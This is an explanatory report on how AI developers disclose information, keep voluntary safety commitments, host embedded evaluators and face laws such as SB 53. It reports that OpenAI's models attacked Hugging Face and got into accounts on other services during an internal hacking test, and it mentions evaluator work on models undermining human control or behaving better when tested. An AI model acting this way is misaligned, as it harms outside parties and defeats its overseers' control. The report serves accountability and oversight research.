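Companies disclose least about the data, computing power and other inputs that go into their models, where trade secrets and lawsuits matter most. On average, they earned 27% of the points for inputs, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for inputs, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none, while IBM earned all 34.

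The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. This fits the theory that companies disclose information when buyers penalise them for withholding it. Someone making pictures with Midjourney probably doesn't ask what data the model was trained on, but a bank that builds a lending tool on someone else's model has reason to, because it may have to explain the tool to its own regulator.

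But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also aren't competing to build the most capable model, so their rivals have less to learn from them, and openness may be one of the few ways they can stand out. Amazon is a partial test, because it sells to businesses but also competes with the largest developers. It scored 39, close to Google's score. That slightly favours the explanation based on competition, although a single company is weak evidence.

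The large frontier developers scored in the middle. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. This seems plausible for companies with a reputation to protect in Washington and Brussels. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place at 14, evidently didn't mind a bad ranking enough to spend staff time avoiding one.

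Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. The gap between scores of 14 and 95 shows that companies have a choice. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because a pressure that affects every company equally won't show up in a comparison between them. A company's priorities may also reflect who its customers are, and the paper itself relies on incentives in its account of the Frontier Model Forum members.

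The scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of this gap may be because more open companies are more willing to write reports, and part because the researchers can't find everything. When they ran an AI agent over the same public material, it found information they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. Anthropic wrote no report but still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

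Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on business customers, although the top-ranked company also focuses on business customers.

The index is a poor guide to what companies reveal about catastrophic risk, because it gives disclosing water use the same one point as disclosing pre-release tests of a model's risks. Most companies publish some risk tests, but few give enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't rule out that training on the test questions raised the scores.

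### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concentrates on safety. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that companies could choose to answer. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing. The July 2026 grades can be set beside the 2025 transparency scores:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall safety grade, 2026 |
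|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind in 2026) | 41 | B− | C |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | D− |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 18 | D− | F |

The two measures mostly agree, although different people produced them a year apart, using different methods. Anthropic leads the frontier developers on both, and xAI and Mistral do badly on both. DeepSeek is the main exception. It publishes its model weights and much about its methods, and the transparency index gives more credit for this than a safety assessment does.

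Every company's grade for information sharing is at least as high as its overall grade, and most are higher. The best grade for "existential safety", which covers preparation for losing control of very capable AI, is D+. The panel evidently thinks companies are better at describing their safety work than at doing enough of it, which is what we would expect if the cost view is right.

The grades depend on judgment, and the people who produce them have views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years to slow AI development and says openly that it wants the grades to put pressure on companies. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which worked on SB 53. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, since a more lenient panel might have given every company higher marks but would probably still have placed Anthropic above Mistral.

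### Late and missing system cards

System cards are the main way the public learns what a developer found when testing a model. In 2025, developers published several system cards late and one not at all.

In February, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. In March, Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a card, and said the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4, and published a card about six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission.

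Haste explains the late cards better than secrecy does, because the companies published them in the end. A company in a close race gains from releasing a model as soon as it is ready, and it can publish the card later. But a card that arrives three weeks late can't help a customer decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and outside researchers can't object to weak tests until millions of people are already using the model.

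Google's and OpenAI's explanations also show how a company can avoid its own disclosure custom by relabelling a release. SB 53 largely prevents this for the models it covers, because the developer must publish its summary by the time it releases the model, and the law defines a frontier model by computing power, not by what the company calls it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model may do its worst damage while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model. And a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.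 Apollo adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators could fill these gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

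Anthropic says it chose the arrangement because some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors if published, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's first results show how well confidential disclosure to an evaluator works.

METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

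METR freely published the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is credible on this subject. A detailed account of how a company uses AI to improve AI would come close to showing rivals how to do the same, and faster rivals could make the risk worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. METR did get useful protections, since it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and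 couldn't discuss.

The bigger difficulty is that much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't check METR's reading. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine. A confidential auditor therefore seems most useful for checking simple facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and least useful for judging contested estimates.

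Embedded evaluators can still publish findings a company would not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR reached the latter view after seeing a private version of the company's report.

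The subject of a review may affect how much is redacted more than the formal terms do. In October, METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The report produced under the stronger terms was more heavily redacted, probably because it concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, which is more valuable to competitors.

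### OpenAI's narrower terms

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a defined task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
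| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own monitors missed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first pilot lasting six weeks. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

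The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

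The rule on employees is reasonable in purpose, because informal remarks can be wrong. But written records often leave out employees' doubts, and the rule gives the company some control over whether the public hears them. Apollo's right to report a refusal therefore matters, because repeated refusals would themselves be informative.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than employee-level access. This seems right, because an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope must ask before looking outside it. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only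 within the chosen training run.

Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than oversight, because OpenAI's own staff are its main audience. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, if they can afford to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

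Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. But the threat may have kept former employees quiet, in which case OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to:

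- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

SB 53 enacts part of this. A frontier developer may not punish employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and it may not use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The protection covers dangers that don't involve breaking the law, which addresses the letter's main complaint. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

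SB 53 protects whistleblowers only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company, not to the press or the public. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. Unlike SB 53, though, it generally requires a suspected breach of the law.

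A dispute at OpenAI has since exposed a gap in the American protections. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for an independent audit of it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

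OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, but wouldn't put in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the attack.

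Without the underlying records, outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies need rules about who sees sensitive information, and a safety researcher can break them. But even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53's whistleblower provisions might not help him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. An embedded evaluator depends on employees speaking frankly, but California law doesn't clearly protect employees who do.

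In a joint letter, the three wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but with less access than Altman had promised in September.

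## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

If AI companies reliably kept their promises, governments could leave much of AI safety to them and do without many laws and inspectors. The companies have made many promises, most prominently at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and can't do.

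*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company may have scored low because it disclosed little rather than because it broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything.

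Companies scored an average of 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 scored zero. Their silence is easier to excuse here than on the other commitments, because publishing details of their defences could help thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%, so a company can evidently describe its security in general terms.

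Saying nothing publicly is much harder to excuse when a company has promised to reward people who report flaws, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies still scored zero on that commitment, and these are probably the clearest cases of broken promises.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 published what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies earned full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images, and the other half averaged 84%.

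Even a high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Some promises were also too vague to break. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The original text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had technically promised very little.

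### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits.

The promise to publish is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept it. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

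Stelling and colleagues, who did the work for the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. The table shows these scores beside those for the White House commitments. The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings within each are comparable.

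| Company | White House commitments, public evidence | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | Not scored |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 50% | Not scored |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | Not scored |
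| Apple | 13% | Not scored |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |

The framework scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, which draws on practices that nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop. It may be fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies already promise. A framework that copied the best existing version of every item would score 54%, three times the median, which makes it hard to argue that stronger promises are impractical. But companies outside the leading five wrote the best version of 16 of the 65 items, and they may have found it easy to promise a lot because nobody was pressing them to keep their promises.

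The gap is widest in governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board oversight. The median score is 20%, while the best existing practices combined would score 75%. Companies could already adopt most of these practices from banks or airlines. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

The frameworks are weak on the central promise from Seoul. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to stop development when its safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. xAI, one of the four highest scorers, wrote only that it "may" shut down the system concerned. OpenAI's framework, and the version of Anthropic's that Stelling and colleagues assessed, also let each company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without them. If several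 companies rely on such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in them. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason to treat that ranking with some caution.

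### How companies revise their frameworks

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, omitted them.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies make such changes and whether they tell their readers. By September 2026, still only twelve developers had published frameworks. Zhu collected every available version and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

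For each material change, Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from that account. Some accounts mention the subject of a change without saying what changed or in which direction, so there are two versions of the rate:

- strict rate = (changes left out + changes only partly announced) ÷ all material changes
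- lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

For example, OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the first version of its framework. In its account of the revision, it fully announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The share of changes not fully announced (the strict rate) was therefore 57%, and the share left out entirely (the lenient rate) was 24%. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

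One of Google DeepMind's changes shows why the two rates differ. Its framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the newer one says "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Without the fixed baseline, if AI research had already sped up by 2026, the company could include those faster years in "historical rates" and conclude that it hadn't reached the threshold. The new text also applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate research, whereas the old text also covered models that could be used that way. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader would learn that the thresholds had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer, so the change counts as silent only on the strict reading.

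Companies differed in how openly they disclosed changes to their promises. Meta stated in its changelog that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI dropped its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside testing. It did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

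Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If we also count the 173 new commitments, additions and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber the weakened ones. But the commitments aren't equally important, and a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop training. A third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta.

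Companies mentioned weakening a commitment about as often as strengthening one, but they were vaguer about the weakening. On the strict reading, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, against 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to deceive, since the people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added.

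Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in stages, and disclosed some more openly than others. The first version of its framework committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its remaining unilateral commitments to pause and explained the decision at length, but its account of that revision left out 27 of the 86 material changes.

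The study has serious limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change, and agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But their strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%.

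The strict rate also falls to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as one unit. Eight revisions are too few to say much about any one company. The study is good evidence that companies leave a lot out of their accounts, and weaker evidence for the exact figures or for the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments.

### The defence that frameworks must change

Companies reply that a framework has to change as they learn. The first thresholds were largely guesses about abilities that no model yet had. A company that could never revise them would have to keep running useless tests or write promises too vague to need revising. In a post that Zhu quotes, Anthropic defended its 2026 revision as a move towards "realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

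This is a good reason to revise a framework, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave changes out of its account of the revision. A company can publish a redline, a copy that marks every edit, with almost no effort. Anthropic does so for most of its revisions, though not for the large one in 2026. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not identify two of them. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list each material change and its direction.

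The defence also fits some changes better than others. If Google DeepMind had learned that its threshold for AI research was wrong, we would expect it to set a better one, but the new threshold is just vaguer. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because rivals hadn't matched it, rather than because it had learned more about the risks of AI.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework can serve as a company's working document or as a promise that outsiders can hold it to. Flexibility is useful in a working document but makes a promise weaker. A company can reasonably ask for the freedom to rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but it can't then offer the same framework as a substitute for regulation.

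### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and the public had come to distrust chemical companies in general. The industry's trade association made every member adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like many AI frameworks, the codes described the procedures a company should have but let it choose its own targets. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

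In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme worked. They compared toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business and for how toxic each chemical was. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly, relative to similar plants, than non-members.

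The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap could have been due to chance. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The study found no sign that Responsible Care improved its members' performance, though it doesn't prove that the program made it worse. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" because it gave careless companies the same credential as careful ones.

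The industry later tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman responded to the research by saying the industry had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had also introduced outside compliance checks and a way to discipline members. His newer research suggested that these changes had helped.

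American nuclear operators have a much better reputation for policing themselves. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced people from the industry to inspect each plant. When Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* described the system, inspectors spent five to six weeks at every site once every two years. INPO also monitors plants' data between visits, according to American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). It keeps its reviews private, but chief executives have to attend a meeting about them (Claims Journal, 2010). James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also credits its numerical grades, their effect on insurance rates, and its independence from both its members and the regulator.

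The chemical industry used peer pressure too, so peer pressure alone can't explain why INPO did better. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year and considered embarrassment its most effective tool. The nuclear operators also had inspectors from outside the company and a government regulator that could close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

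| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | US nuclear operators | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | 130 to 160 | 26 in about 2010 | 12 |
| Who sets the standard | The trade association | INPO, with its members | Each company |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO's inspectors | Mostly the company itself |
| What happens to a company that falls short | Gentle pressure from other members | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Public criticism, unless a law applies |

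The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. King and Lenox rely on a detailed case study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement. But King's later findings are in line with Rees's judgement, since Responsible Care seems to have improved after it added outside checks and discipline.

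Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, share a reputation and know more about their technology than any regulator does. But AI companies compete fiercely and guard their methods, whereas nuclear utilities barely competed and so could share what they learned. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar doubts about copying INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, in offshore drilling, where companies also worry about trade secrets and competition law.

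World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* stresses that a nuclear operator also can't run a plant without the government's permission, whereas an AI developer needs no licence to release a model. Without the threat of losing permission to operate, an AI version of INPO might turn out more like the early Responsible Care. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, written after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI has to INPO's inspectors, but each company still negotiates what its own evaluators may see and publish.

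## Whether legal duties change what companies do

A company can easily drop a voluntary promise or quietly rewrite it. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice are meant to make this harder by giving legal force to safety frameworks, documents that AI companies invented for themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must give its framework to the AI Office, but has to publish a summary only if this would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under both sets of rules, the company writes much of the standard that officials will hold it to.

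### Enforcing rules that companies write

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named the approach in which a regulator requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan and carry it out. The regulator doesn't specify which equipment to use or how much harm the company may cause. American meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies where contamination could occur and sets its own controls, and federal inspectors check the plan and the records. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach best suited industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the harm they want to prevent. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions.

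The approach also answers some of the companies' objections. Legislators don't have to define dangerous capabilities in a statute that would soon be out of date, and a company can change its tests when a new kind of model appears. Because each company writes its own plan, it has little basis for claiming that the plan is impossible to follow.

The main drawback is that the law punishes precise promises more than vague ones. Suppose one company promises to run 40 named tests before every release, and its staff skip one. Another promises "appropriate testing" and runs ten. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first ran nearly four times as many tests. Its lawyers will presumably suggest a vaguer framework. Zhu found that companies have already weakened many of their commitments, but did not test whether legal risk was the reason.

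The drawback is smaller in Europe, because the duties in Article 55 apply whatever a framework contains, and the Commission can find a weak framework inadequate. California's attorney general mostly has to rely on what the company itself has said. California's fines are also small compared with the cost of a delay. In the invented example, the safety test cost the company $170 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so fines alone would justify that expense only if the company expected to pay for 170 violations.

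### The first complaint under SB 53

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

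OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

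Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, and that timing could matter legally. OpenAI did nothing wrong if it was only explaining an existing rule, but if it was narrowing the rule, it had arguably changed its framework, and SB 53 gave it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against whoever drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project here. But SB 53 contains no such instruction. It also excuses statements about compliance made in good faith and on reasonable grounds,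 so a company may be safer with an ambiguous framework than with a clear one.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so his group can't take OpenAI to court over it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

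In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, despite having committed to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of claim should be easier to settle, since anyone can check whether an assessment is public.

### How OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face

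By then, Bonta's office had a more serious matter to deal with. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The public learned about the attack, and about similar incidents, in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing whose models caused it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives a security alert and connects its own models to the attack |
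| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its models also got into accounts on other services |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to Altman |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |
| September | California opens a formal investigation, then serves a subpoena |
| 30 September | OpenAI says it has sent incident notices to 100 third parties |
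| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, a day after it made the connection. But it had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion publicly and, according to the attorneys general, had reported it to the FBI.

Details of the attack took longer to come out. On 23 July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the attack by saying the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own investigation the same day. Five weeks isn't unreasonable for a complicated investigation, and the outside report let readers partly check OpenAI's account.

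OpenAI and California disagree about who first noticed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says the company found the link itself and then notified Hugging Face. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models had broken into another company.

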